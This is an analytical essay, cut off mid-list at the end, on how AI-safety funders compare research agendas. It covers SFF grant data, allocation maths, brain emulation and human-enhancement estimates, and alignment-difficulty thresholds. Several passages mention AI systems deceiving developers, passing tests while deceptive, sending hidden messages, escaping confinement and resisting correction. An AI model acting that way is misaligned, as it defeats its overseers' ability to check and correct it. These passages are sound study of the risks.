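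SFF told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. In that time they had to skim roughly 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50, which allows at most 36 minutes for each opinion. The poster found that the job took much longer and never read a whole application. A reply from SFF's side confirmed the numbers of proposals but corrected several other details, noting for instance that recommenders could divide the proposals among themselves.

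Even so, the poster guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. If that is right, a better system would less than double what the grants achieve, which is a small gain compared with the tenfold or thousandfold differences that people report between research projects. The poster had just argued that the process was bad, so the guess is unlikely to be flattery.

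### What the 2025 grants show about agent theory

SFF publishes the amount that each track recommended for each successful applicant. Six of the recipients in 2025 clearly work on agent theory:

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average of all recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
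| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |

Together they received about $1.7 million, or 5% of the total. The Main Track gave them 4% of its money and the Freedom Track 5%, while the Fairness Track gave them nothing. These grants are evidence that some well-informed people consider agent theory a good use of an additional dollar. But the 5% share doesn't show how much value they place on agent theory as a whole, because an agenda with only a few qualified researchers can reach diminishing returns quickly, however valuable those researchers are.

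Grant amounts can be a misleading guide to how recommenders valued an organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $1,607,000, of which the Main Track recommended $46,000 and the Freedom Track $1,561,000. Conflicts of interest may partly explain the gap, because two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. In 2021 recommenders couldn't fund organisations in which they had a conflict of interest, and if the same rule applied in 2025, neither of them could have supported MIRI. The grant is also weak evidence of how recommenders valued agent theory, because MIRI had by then turned mainly to policy and public communication.

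A year earlier, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed a $54,000 recommendation for MIRI, all of it from the Freedom Track. At least two of that track's three recommenders were the same in both years. The track's total then grew from $3.29 million to $13.99 million, and SFF began to offer matching pledges, which pay out only if an organisation raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a boost in the calculation, and $1,392,000 of MIRI's later recommendation was a matching pledge. The published figures don't show how much of the thirtyfold increase came from these changes and how much from a higher opinion of MIRI.

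SFF also publishes an estimate of how it would allocate more money, which is rare among funders. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million would be divided using the same curves. MIRI received nearly 5% of the original money but would get $160,000, about 1%, of the extra $15 million. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, received less than 2% of the original money but would get $1,210,000, or 8%, of the extra $15 million. A donor who copied SFF's existing grants would therefore give too much to MIRI and too little to METR, by the recommenders' judgement.

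### A separate pot for human enhancement

Human enhancement was a marginal part of the 2025 round. SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, which could make germline engineering more practical. At least two recommenders publicly dissociated themselves from the grant, but SFF did not publish their reasons. No recipient is described as working on brain emulation, but most descriptions read only "general support".

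For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund created a separate round for human self-enhancement, with an estimated $2–4 million and its own recommenders. The organisers argue that more intelligent humans would have a better chance of keeping pace with AI. This aim is broader than solving alignment, so a project could win funding in this round without being a promising way to solve alignment.

A separate round lets people who understand biology judge biological projects. It also makes enhancement projects compete only with each other. The most important comparison, between enhancement and everything else, is made when someone sets the round's budget at $2–4 million rather than, say, $20 million. SFF says the new rounds are meant to support kinds of work that earlier rounds may have neglected, but it gives no calculation for the amount.

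Accurate comparisons between projects are much more valuable when money is scarce. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applicants as an SFF recommender in 2021. A project then mostly needed to be better than saving the money for later, so recommenders had little need to know whether it was twice or ten times as good as another. By 2025, SFF had more high-quality applicants than it could fully support, so each grant displaced another good one.

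### Dividing $100 million

A funder who cares only about expected value may still spread grants across several agendas, because the best opportunities in each one run out.

Suppose that doubling the money in an agenda always adds the same amount of value, so that going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. The value is then proportional to the logarithm of the money. Let three agendas have weights of 6, 3 and 1, which combine their chances of success with how much good success would do, and let *A*, *B* and *C* be the millions of dollars each receives:

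total value = 6 ln *A* + 3 ln *B* + ln *C*

If the three agendas receive *A*, *B* and *C* dollars, the next dollar is worth 6/*A* in the first, 3/*B* in the second and 1/*C* in the third. If these values differ, the funder can do more good by moving a dollar from the agenda with the lowest value to the one with the highest. The best division of $100 million therefore makes them equal, with $60 million for the first agenda, $30 million for the second and $10 million for the third. If returns didn't fall as funding grew, the funder should give the whole $100 million to the first agenda.

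This rule fails when an agenda needs a lot of money to achieve anything. Suppose the third agenda produces nothing with less than $40 million but otherwise follows the same curve. Counting value from the first $1 million in each agenda, three possible divisions compare as follows:

| Division (millions) | Value without a minimum | Value if the third agenda needs $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 37.1 | 34.8 |
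| 67, 33, 0 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| 40, 20, 40 | 34.8 | 34.8 |

With the $40 million minimum, the funder should drop the third agenda. The $10 million that the rule assigns it would be wasted, and giving it $40 million would take too much from the other two. A minimum of $20 million would be worth paying, even though it is twice what the rule assigns. The break-even minimum in this example is about $32 million.

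The minimum useful grant for agent theory is very small, since a few hundred thousand dollars can support a researcher. The minimum for brain emulation is much larger if the goal is a complete emulation, though a small grant can still improve a scanning method. A funder who prefers to make many modest grants will therefore tend to favor agent theory over emulation, even if both have the same expected value at full scale.

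The ideal division also applies to the whole field, not to each donor. If other donors have already given the three agendas $80 million, $15 million and $5 million, the next dollar is worth 0.075 in the first and 0.2 in each of the others. A donor with $1 million should therefore give nothing to the first agenda, even though it has the highest weight. If each donor copied the 60:30:10 split, the imbalance would largely remain.

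### Many unlikely ideas

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, makes a different argument for variety. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the probability that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is more than 99%.

This result depends mostly on the approaches being independent. Suppose instead that none of the 100 approaches can succeed unless dangerous AI takes at least 20 years to arrive, that there is a 10% chance of this, and that each approach then has a 10% chance of success. Each still has a 1% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now just under 10%, and funding more approaches of the same kind can't raise it above 10%. Brain emulation and human enhancement largely have this problem, because both need time. A funder who already supports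 one gains little protection against short timelines by adding the other.

AE Studio, for example, originally planned to use its profits to develop brain–computer interfaces, partly so that enhanced people could solve alignment. It shifted its effort towards technical alignment research when it came to expect advanced AI sooner. It still saw possible value in enhancement, and suggested that AI might speed up the development of brain interfaces, which could then help human researchers.

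### Small grants as experiments

A funder can also have good reason to support an agenda with a lower expected value than the alternatives. Suppose a funder has $50 million and an established agenda produces 1 unit of good per $1 million, so spending everything on it gives 50 units. A long shot has a 10% chance of producing 8 units per $1 million and otherwise produces nothing, for an average of 0.8 units per $1 million.

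But if a $2 million pilot would show whether the long shot works, the funder should pay for it. There is a 10% chance that the remaining $48 million will then produce 384 units, and a 90% chance that the funder will spend it on the established agenda instead and get 48. The average is 81.6 units, not counting anything the pilot itself achieves.

Open Philanthropy calls a related idea "giving to learn". It has found that its interest in a cause, including its willingness to pay, strongly affects which opportunities it hears about. Researchers are unlikely to write careful proposals for an agenda that nobody funds, so a funder who waits for good proposals before showing interest may never see them.

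Open Philanthropy made early grants to MIRI, which then still focused on agent theory, despite doubting its research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and outside academics review several of MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could support. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because so few people were qualified to judge the work that Open Philanthropy's own verdict could easily be wrong. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, published another sceptical assessment. He thought that MIRI's theory was unlikely to apply to real AI systems and found research on AI that learns to reason from humans more promising.

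Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One reason was that a respected machine-learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The funder was responding to new evidence, but that evidence was about the quality of the mathematics, and even excellent mathematics may have no effect on how companies build AI. For agent theory, as for most long shots, a small grant can test whether researchers can make progress much sooner than it can test whether the progress will matter.

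### Too few people to judge

All of these methods need people who can recognise good work. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) warns that AI safety funding and the number of researchers are growing so fast that funders will struggle to direct the money well. Hiring and training professional grantmakers is slow, so the post recommends giving budgets to individuals with specialised knowledge and increasing the budgets of those who choose well. The software team behind the S-process is also trying to help more donors draw on expertise. According to *Lightcone Commons*, the team's tools have helped distribute more than $100 million, and its new platform lets donors defer to evaluators and share the cost of projects.

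Good judges may disagree on rankings, even within a narrow field. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* explained that MATS mentors choose trainees by quite different criteria, so there is no single ranking in which each trainee is slightly worse than the one before.

Someone also has to set each specialist's budget. In the S-process, Tallinn does this through his curves for the recommenders, though he may know less about each field than they do.

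### Reasons for keeping the numbers private

Karnofsky gives one reason explicitly. He fears that staff who have to justify every grant in public will avoid the ones that are hard to explain, and he thinks easily explained ideas are more likely to have other funders already. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff write internal recommendations first, and other people turned them into public versions once decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Karnofsky's concern is a good reason not to make publication a condition of each grant, but a weaker reason not to publish rough estimates for whole agendas some time after the decisions.

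Under its stated policy, SFF may share applicants' materials and its evaluations with its advisers, affiliates and other funders, but with no one else unless the applicant gives permission. SFF doesn't explain the policy, but a plausible reason is that a public low score could hurt an organisation's fundraising and make others reluctant to apply. That reason applies much less to a combined figure for an agenda with many applicants, although agent theory is so small that readers might guess which researchers a low figure referred to.

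The time needed to produce estimates is a less convincing explanation. Sempere's quick estimates took only a few hours per grant, and SFF's recommenders have already drawn their curves by the time the round ends. False precision is a more serious worry, since a curve drawn in half an hour may look authoritative in a published table. Neither funder has given this as its reason for withholding agenda-level numbers, though Karnofsky's doubt that funders can quantify expected value suggests a similar concern.

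Secrecy makes a funder's judgments harder for outsiders to check. The $1.7 million limit came to light because another recommender could see the curves, and a donor outside the process could not have noticed it. Karnofsky also acknowledged that he was friends, and even shared a house, with people whose advice he relied on, and that Open Philanthropy would sometimes back grants that its friends strongly supported and few others did. He thought that excluding friends would lose too many good ideas, and promised to disclose such ties and look for opposing views. Those are sensible precautions, but outsiders can check them only if they can also see what the funder believed about the alternatives.

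SFF allows recommenders to publish their own inputs if they protect their colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy. SFF could also group applicants by agenda and publish the average curve for each group large enough to hide individual scores. The simulations with an extra $5 million and $15 million already use the same data. These curves would show other donors how much more money the recommenders thought each agenda could use well, though they would not include probabilities of success or basis points.

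## How advocates of brain emulation and human enhancement compare their options

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the recommenders for SFF's 2026 enhancement round, compares the options in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), posted under the name tsvibt. Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment before switching to human enhancement, still favours germline engineering and is sceptical of brain emulation, "partly due to difficulty but mainly due to danger". O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked neither agenda, so anyone comparing them has to rely mostly on advocates' essays and neuroscientists' cost estimates.

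### Why pessimists about alignment want smarter people

In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for germline engineering to help, tsvibt compares solving alignment within 15 years to the ancient Greeks reaching the moon in that time. In tsvibt's view, the field lacks insight more than money, so adding researchers of today's ability would not help enough. According to tsvibt, Eliezer Yudkowsky also sees enhancement as a main solution, provided the world first delays AGI for a while.

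A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. According to tsvibt, if enhancement is the only lasting solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause by a year.

Both agendas therefore depend on their technology arriving before dangerous AI or during a halt in AI development. Emulation depends more on a halt, because djbinder expects emulation to come after AGI. tsvibt also wants a pause, but thinks AGI may be decades away. In the earlier *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, tsvibt gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years. djbinder, writing in 2026, expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10.

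tsvibt also argues from neglect, asking whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to work on speeding up enhancement. That is a fair point about marginal value, but the third person adds little if the work can't finish in time.

### Eight ways to raise intelligence

The 2024 overview by tsvibt covers a wide range of methods. Some copy what nature has already worked out, by using genetic variants that are more common in intelligent people. Others require scientists to understand the brain well enough to improve it. The main options are:

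- **Germline engineering:** selecting or editing a genome could add more than 50 IQ points.
- **Gene editing in adult brains:** the optimistic limit is two or three standard deviations, because many of the relevant genes have finished their work by adulthood.
- **Extra connections within one brain:** a major effect would probably take more than a million electrode connections, while current implants have fewer than 10,000.
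- **Connections between two people's brains:** these might need only a hundredth as many, but the gain in problem-solving ability is unclear.
- **Transplanted neurons:** surgeons would add more than 100 million, which nobody yet knows how to grow to a high standard.
- **Signalling molecules:** drugs might restore a childlike ability to learn, with unknown side effects.
- **Brain emulation:** programmers would improve a simulated brain, which no skull would limit in size.
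- **Tools and habits of thought:** these range from search engines to mathematical proof, and tsvibt thinks their benefits are hard to scale up.

tsvibt derives the figure for germline engineering from existing genetic scores, which explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. Their correlation with IQ is therefore at least √0.12, or about 0.35, which tsvibt rounds down to a third. Choosing a genome 10 standard deviations above average on the score would raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. tsvibt guesses that producing such a genome would take a few months and very roughly $100,000 if a technique for repeated selection among cells works.

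That is less than half of tsvibt's goal of seven standard deviations. But if the enhanced children varied as much as other people do, between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 would reach that goal, compared with one in a trillion people today. The plan therefore needs many thousands of enhanced children. It also needs a way to give the selected cell the chemical markings that let an embryo develop normally, which tsvibt calls the main bottleneck.

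The overview opens with a summary table whose numbers tsvibt labels as made up. Emulation has the table's worst rating for value drift, the danger that a method changes what a person cares about. Elsewhere the units differ from method to method. Nobody knows how many IQ points a million electrodes would add, so readers can't use the numbers to rank electrodes against gene editing. tsvibt ranks the methods in words, calling germline engineering "the way that will work", and gave much the same order in the 2026 call for applications.

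### What a brain emulation would cost

Most cost estimates for emulation are for mapping a brain's wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $70 million and a human brain $86 billion. E11 Bio (2024) expects its own technique to make mapping at least 100 times cheaper. That would cut the 2023 mouse estimate that Schons cites from $7–21 billion to roughly $70–210 million.

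djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. Another method swells the tissue until its connections are visible under cheaper light microscopes. Combining this method with faster optics might lower the cost to $4 billion, though that covers only about 16,000 microscopes and not the staff to run them.

Besides a map of the brain, researchers need to know how neurons respond to signals and how they change as a person learns. Carboncopies, a foundation that maintains a roadmap to emulation, describes extraordinary progress in mapping structure but says that detailed recordings from living brains are still difficult to get. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that recording individual cells throughout a human brain will probably never be possible. Most current models leave out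 learning. By djbinder's estimate, laboratories might need a million measurements, costing about $100 million, or 100 million measurements, costing $5–10 billion, to work out the rules of learning.

In a passage that djbinder quotes, Schons estimates that if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. Either cost could easily be ten times higher. Emulations of the smaller brains may come fairly soon, since the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports an estimate of three to eight years for complete zebrafish and fruit fly emulations.

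By djbinder's estimate, even a successful emulation of an expert would cost 40 to 200 times as much per hour as hiring the human expert. This weakens the case for running many copies of trusted people.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, describes ways neuroscience could help make AI safer without a complete brain emulation. These include imitating the brain's representations and architecture, training AI systems on brain data, and using methods from neuroscience to interpret AI. Mineault and colleagues call many of these routes speculative, but they want a national laboratory, non-profit or start-up to build some of the tools and datasets needed, which would speed up neuroscience even if they did not make AI safer.

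The table shows which factors of an expected value the main estimates include. A dash means the estimate has no figure for that factor.

| Estimate | Cost | Date | Chance of success | Effect on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering, tsvibt's overview | About $100,000 to select a genome | – | "Will work" | – |
| Germline engineering, discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* | $200 million–$1 billion | 5–10 years, plus childhood | – | – |
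| Enhancement, *FAQ* | – | Year 40 instead of year 50 (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 1–5 percentage points |
| Wiring map, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* | $1 billion (mouse), $100 billion (human) as budget thresholds | – | – | – |
| Emulation, Schons | $1 billion (mouse), tens of billions (human) | 2030s (mouse), late 2040s (human) | – | – |
| Emulation, djbinder | $4–100 billion to scan a human brain | About a year or more after AGI | 10% that it is useful in principle | 0.3 basis points per $1 billion |

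Only djbinder connects money to a reduction in risk. For enhancement, the cost and the effect come from different sources, and neither source includes a probability of adoption. tsvibt expects demand to be high because the same technology could protect children from disease and millions of parents have already used in vitro fertilisation. But tsvibt also calls germline engineering the most politically contentious method.

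### Arriving too late

The table's figure of 5–10 years for a well-funded programme is a guess by one participant in an online discussion. Another guessed about 50 years, expecting scientists to raise one lightly modified generation before attempting larger changes. Even on the faster schedule, the first enhanced researchers would start work in about 25 to 30 years.

In the *FAQ*, tsvibt answers the objection with a calculation. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, that it kills everyone if it arrives first, and that enhancement permanently ends the danger once it is ready. Getting enhancement in year 40 instead of year 50 then prevents the catastrophes that would have happened in between. With a yearly chance of 10%, that is 0.9^40 − 0.9^50, or just under 1 percentage point. tsvibt works out the first two rows below, and the third applies the same formula to a higher chance:

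| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait | Chance of no AGI for 30 years | Gain from year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 21% | 516 basis points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 4% | 96 basis points |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.1% | 1.2 basis points |

tsvibt calls 10% extremely aggressive and concludes that speeding up enhancement is valuable even then. But doubling the chance again cuts the gain by a factor of 80. The figures are also upper limits, because they assume that enhancement works, that people use it and that it removes all of the danger. If enhanced people had a 10% chance of ending the danger, the gain in the middle row would be about 10 basis points.

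Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much good a strategy would do in it. A route that takes 30 years can still be the better choice if it would do far more good when completed before AGI. If the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, it would need to do about five times as much good as a route that requires the same resources and works on any timeline, and about 800 times as much if the chance is 20%.

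Critics who accept the case for enhancement often suggest working on adults, who don't need 20 years to grow up. tsvibt would join a project to enhance adults if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project, but doubts that a smaller one would be faster. Geneticists can already learn from billions of people which variants are associated with intelligence, while someone testing a brain implant might wait a year for a single data point and then spend several more years developing the next version. One researcher who left the field for alignment disagreed in a comment on tsvibt's overview. They saw more promise in brain–computer interfaces and thought there wasn't enough time for even one enhanced generation.

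### Speeding up AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, also by tsvibt, argues that partial results, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, could help AI companies. Researchers will also be tempted to fill gaps in their data with machine learning. Training finds whatever works, whether or not a human brain does it that way, so the system may gain abilities faster than human values.

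Supporters of emulation might reply that a secret project could keep its partial results to itself, but tsvibt doubts that so large an effort could avoid leaks. They might also suggest copying only the brain's fast electrical activity and leaving out learning. tsvibt answers that the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds but could not form new ideas, and would be about as useful as existing language models. tsvibt accepts that emulation could be worth racing for if a company had already extracted the brain's dangerous algorithms, since there would then be less left to reveal.

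djbinder expects much less harm, estimating that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. One reason is that neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. tsvibt agrees that few ideas have made that journey so far, but thinks this is because brain research has not got very far. Both could be right, if the danger is small now and grows as the field approaches success.

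By djbinder's estimate, the same $100 million reduces risk by 0.03 basis points. If an extra year of preparation would reduce risk by 11 basis points, or about a tenth of a percentage point, losing one day of preparation would cancel that benefit. Many people who worry about AI would value a year more highly than that, so for them djbinder's estimate implies that the investment is harmful if it loses even a day.

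Enhancement could also speed up AI development. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt suggests that very intelligent people may be drawn to theoretical AI research, which regulators can't easily detect because it needs no large data centre. Alignment might benefit less from the extra brainpower, since its ideas are harder to test and researchers often have to solve its problems in sequence. A commenter added that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none work on AI risk.

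tsvibt's main reply is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Building an AI that causes havoc is easier than building one that reliably helps, so extra intelligence should favour the harder task. tsvibt also points out that few people think making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk, and that today's level is unlikely to be the safest one possible. *HIA and X-risk part 2* contains an answer to this: laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could make dangerous research harder to control.

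tsvibt says that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, correcting that is itself a hard problem that cleverer people could help solve. This is plausible in the long run, but the same people could advance AI before they reform society.

### Whether enhanced or emulated people would keep human values

An emulated person would start with human values only if the copy was accurate. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood, memory and judgement, and djbinder thinks an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane". tsvibt adds that the deeper brain structures most involved in values are more varied than the cortex and therefore harder to model. Even an accurate copy could accidentally change its values while making itself more intelligent. tsvibt would accept that risk, with safeguards, because the alternative could be extinction.

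The case for enhancement is stronger here. An enhanced child has an ordinary human brain and upbringing, and the size of the skull limits how powerful one person can become. tsvibt stops at seven standard deviations because larger changes would add unnecessary risk. But scientists can measure IQ much more easily than wisdom, so they may produce people who are more capable but no wiser. tsvibt hopes that if enough parents use the technology, some of the children will by chance be both capable and wise.

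### Why an uncertain sign is worse than an uncertain size

Suppose two programmes each have an expected value of 1 basis point. The first can't do harm, while the second has an expected benefit of 10 basis points and an expected harm of 9. If the estimate for the first is off by up to 20%, its true value is between 0.8 and 1.2. If the estimate of harm for the second is off by up to 20%, its true value is between −0.8 and 2.8, so it could be more than twice as good as the first or worse than doing nothing. Estimates for emulation are off by far more than 20%.

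The usual ways of coping with uncertainty also work less well. A small pilot normally risks only money, but if tsvibt is right about partial results, an emulation pilot with impressive partial results could do more harm than one that fails. Supporting several agendas at once does not solve the problem, because a harmful one can undo the good that the others do. And one funder who thinks an agenda is valuable can go ahead even if nine others think it is dangerous.

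People may agree about what research will produce but disagree about whether it is a benefit. Mineault and colleagues hope that a partial understanding of the brain will make AI more robust and easier to interpret, while tsvibt expects the same understanding to make AI more powerful before anyone can control it.

A funder who supported only the safer parts of the agenda would leave out the work that emulation most needs. Mapping the brain's wiring seems less dangerous than discovering how neurons learn, and tsvibt gives this view a little credence. But djbinder considers research on the rules of learning the most valuable early investment in emulation, and an emulation without those rules could not form a lasting memory.

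## Whether rankings depend on how hard alignment is

Two people could rank the same agendas in opposite orders, without either making a mistake, if they disagree about whether AI companies will align very capable systems with roughly their current methods. Someone who expects this to work has little reason to fund agent theory, while someone who expects the methods to fail once systems are clever enough to deceive their developers has little reason to fund improvements to them. On one view, this means no neutral ranking exists, because an agenda's value depends on which of the feared problems turn out to be real.

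Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a plan whose value depends on how hard alignment is. Developers would train an AI system in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspect it with tools that show how it works internally. Hubinger thought the tools could plausibly catch a system that had learned a slightly wrong goal, but probably not one that was actively deceptive. The plan's value could therefore drop from high to very low if deception is common rather than rare.

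People who favour numerical estimates reply that a funder faces this kind of uncertainty in every decision. The funder can give each view of the problem a probability, estimate what each agenda would achieve if that view were right, and average the results.

### The probability at which the order changes

Suppose that the same grant could go to a mainstream agenda, which improves companies' current methods, or to agent theory. These invented numbers show how many basis points of risk it would remove:

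| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream agenda | 10 | 0.1 |
| Agent theory | 0.5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that alignment is hard. The expected values are:

mainstream agenda = 10 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p* = 10 − 9.9*p*

agent theory = 0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 0.5 + 1.5*p*

The two agendas have equal expected value when 9.5 = 11.4*p*, so *p*, the chance that alignment is hard, is about 0.83. Agent theory is the better choice only for a funder who thinks that chance is above 83%. At 75%, the mainstream agenda still removes about 2.6 basis points and agent theory only 1.6. The threshold is high because the mainstream agenda's advantage if alignment is easy (9.5 basis points) is much larger than agent theory's advantage if it is hard (1.9).

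The threshold depends heavily on the least certain numbers in the table. If alignment is easy, companies may solve it without the grant, so the mainstream agenda might remove only 1 basis point instead of 10. The threshold would then fall from 83% to 21%. If agent theory removed 1 basis point in the hard case instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 91%. So two funders who agree on how hard alignment is can still disagree about which agenda to fund.

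Averaging gives a funder a way to choose, but the choice depends on how much weight each adviser gets. Suppose one adviser puts *p* at 50% and another at 95%. If the funder weights them equally, the average is 72.5% and the mainstream agenda ranks higher. If the funder gives the second adviser three times as much weight as the first, the average is about 84% and agent theory ranks higher.

The calculation also shows the value of finding out how hard alignment is. At the threshold, either agenda removes 1.75 basis points on average. A funder who learned the truth before choosing would remove 10 basis points one time in six and 2 otherwise, or about 3.3 on average. Research that settled the question early could therefore nearly double the value of the grant, even if it didn't itself make any AI system safer.

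### Evidence that the two sides read differently

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, offers some evidence that alignment may be easier than pessimists think. It reports that more capable models have also become more aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But it adds that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes, and that developers have not fully solved problems such as making models resistant to deliberate attacks.

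How much this should change a funder's estimate depends on what they expected to see. Suppose a funder puts the chance that alignment is hard at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and thinks such progress is twice as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. The odds then fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, which is just below the threshold in the first version of the example, so the funder should switch from agent theory to the mainstream agenda.

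Another funder who starts at 90% may believe that a deceptive system would behave as well in tests as an honest one. Good test results therefore don't change that funder's estimate, and they keep funding agent theory. More tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. The two funders would need a test whose result they expect to depend on who is right, such as whether researchers can train a system to deceive them and then reliably catch it.

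### What the overviews record

Overviews of alignment research could help a funder apply this method by showing which problems each agenda addresses. The most detailed is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's guide to about 70 agendas. Most entries give a theory of change, the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer, and many list which of 13 core problems the agenda could help with. The entries also give a target case, meaning how hard alignment would be in the situations the agenda is meant for.

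In the review's optimistic case, an AI system's written reasoning reveals what it is really doing, and systems find it hard to deceive people without practice. In the worst case, systems commonly seek power, deceive people from the start and send one another hidden messages. The pessimistic case falls between these two. Many entries also use the label "average".

The entry for companies' main approach, which is to keep adjusting models until they behave well, shows how much an agenda can depend on such beliefs. Its theory of change is mostly a list of assumptions, including that progress will be smooth, that dangerous abilities are harder to develop than alignment, and that models learn roughly human concepts. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on this approach. The entries closest to the four long shots are:

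| Long shot | Closest entry | Theory of change | Target case | Core problems | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Guaranteed-Safe AI | Get trustworthy results from untrusted AI, or put a provably safe gatekeeper between it and its users | Worst case | 5 | 10–100 |
| Agent theory | Agent foundations | Work out what alignment requires of any agent, then design systems that stay safe as they reflect on themselves | Worst case | 3 | Not given |
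| Brain emulation | None; the nearest is Brainlike-AGI Safety | Learn how the brain produces social instincts and adapt some of them for AI | Worst case | None listed | 1–5 |
| Human enhancement | None | – | – | – | – |

Formal methods and agent theory both address two core problems: human values are hard to specify, and goals learned in training may fail in new situations. Formal methods might also help with AI that fools its supervisors, AI that escapes confinement, and the difficulty of negotiating with a superintelligence. Agent theory also addresses a third problem, which is that a system with a goal has reasons to resist correction.

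The review doesn't rank the agendas. According to *Methodology*, the page on how Arb Research made the review, the core problems listed for each agenda are a best guess at what it would affect if it succeeded, and don't account for its chance of success. An agenda's value also isn't proportional to the number of problems listed, because some may be imaginary and others fatal. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and warns that leaving out a researcher or paper is not strong evidence against its relevance.

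Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 29 agendas that address goals failing in new situations and 26 that address AI fooling its supervisors. It lists none that address the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent catastrophe would be too complex for people to understand. Someone who takes that problem seriously might place a very high value on the first agenda to address it. Human enhancement is an obvious candidate, since smarter people could check more complicated plans, but the review covers technical work on AI and has no entry for it.

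*Appendices to the live agendas* listed enhancement in 2023 and gave its whole theory of change as "maybe this makes us better at alignment research". It grouped enhancement with other biological approaches, with a guessed cost of a billion dollars for the group. The nearest entry in the 2024 edition was about researchers using language models to extend their own thinking, which doesn't require changing the brain.

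The review has always had a more modest purpose than ranking agendas. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, said that nobody can improve the allocation of resources without knowing the current allocation, and that directing donations was not its main aim. No 2026 edition appears to have come out yet. Casper and Mindermann published a newer overview in July 2026, but it organises research by function, such as assessing risks or verifying that a system works as specified.

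### Disputes over the labels

The researchers don't always accept the labels. Alex Altair of Dovetail objected when *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed the group's work as a possible answer to the problem of negotiating with a superintelligence. Altair said that Dovetail was mostly trying to describe the core problems precisely enough for other people to solve, avoid or postpone them, rather than trying to solve them itself. The entry now uses much of that wording. To value Dovetail's work, a funder would therefore have to estimate how much it helps every other agenda, which can't be learned from a list of problems.

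For formal methods, the argument is about what a guarantee could cover. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a supporter wrote that the approach is meant for AI systems that people can no longer safely deal with directly, because the systems may be able to exploit human psychology. A critic strongly expected it to fail there, and asked how anyone could write a specification that rules out psychological manipulation. The critic saw two ways around the problem: not building such systems, or limiting them to tasks whose answers people can prove correct and unique. Dalrymple has since chosen the second, although he estimates that such tasks are only a small part of the economy. Formal methods may therefore deserve the "worst case" label only for those tasks.

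### Earlier comparisons

Hubinger's 2020 comparison is narrower than the Shallow Review but goes deeper into each proposal. It asks four questions:

- **Outer alignment:** would people want a system that really pursued the goal used in training?
- **Inner alignment:** will training produce a system that pursues that goal?
- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead afford this kind of training without losing the lead?
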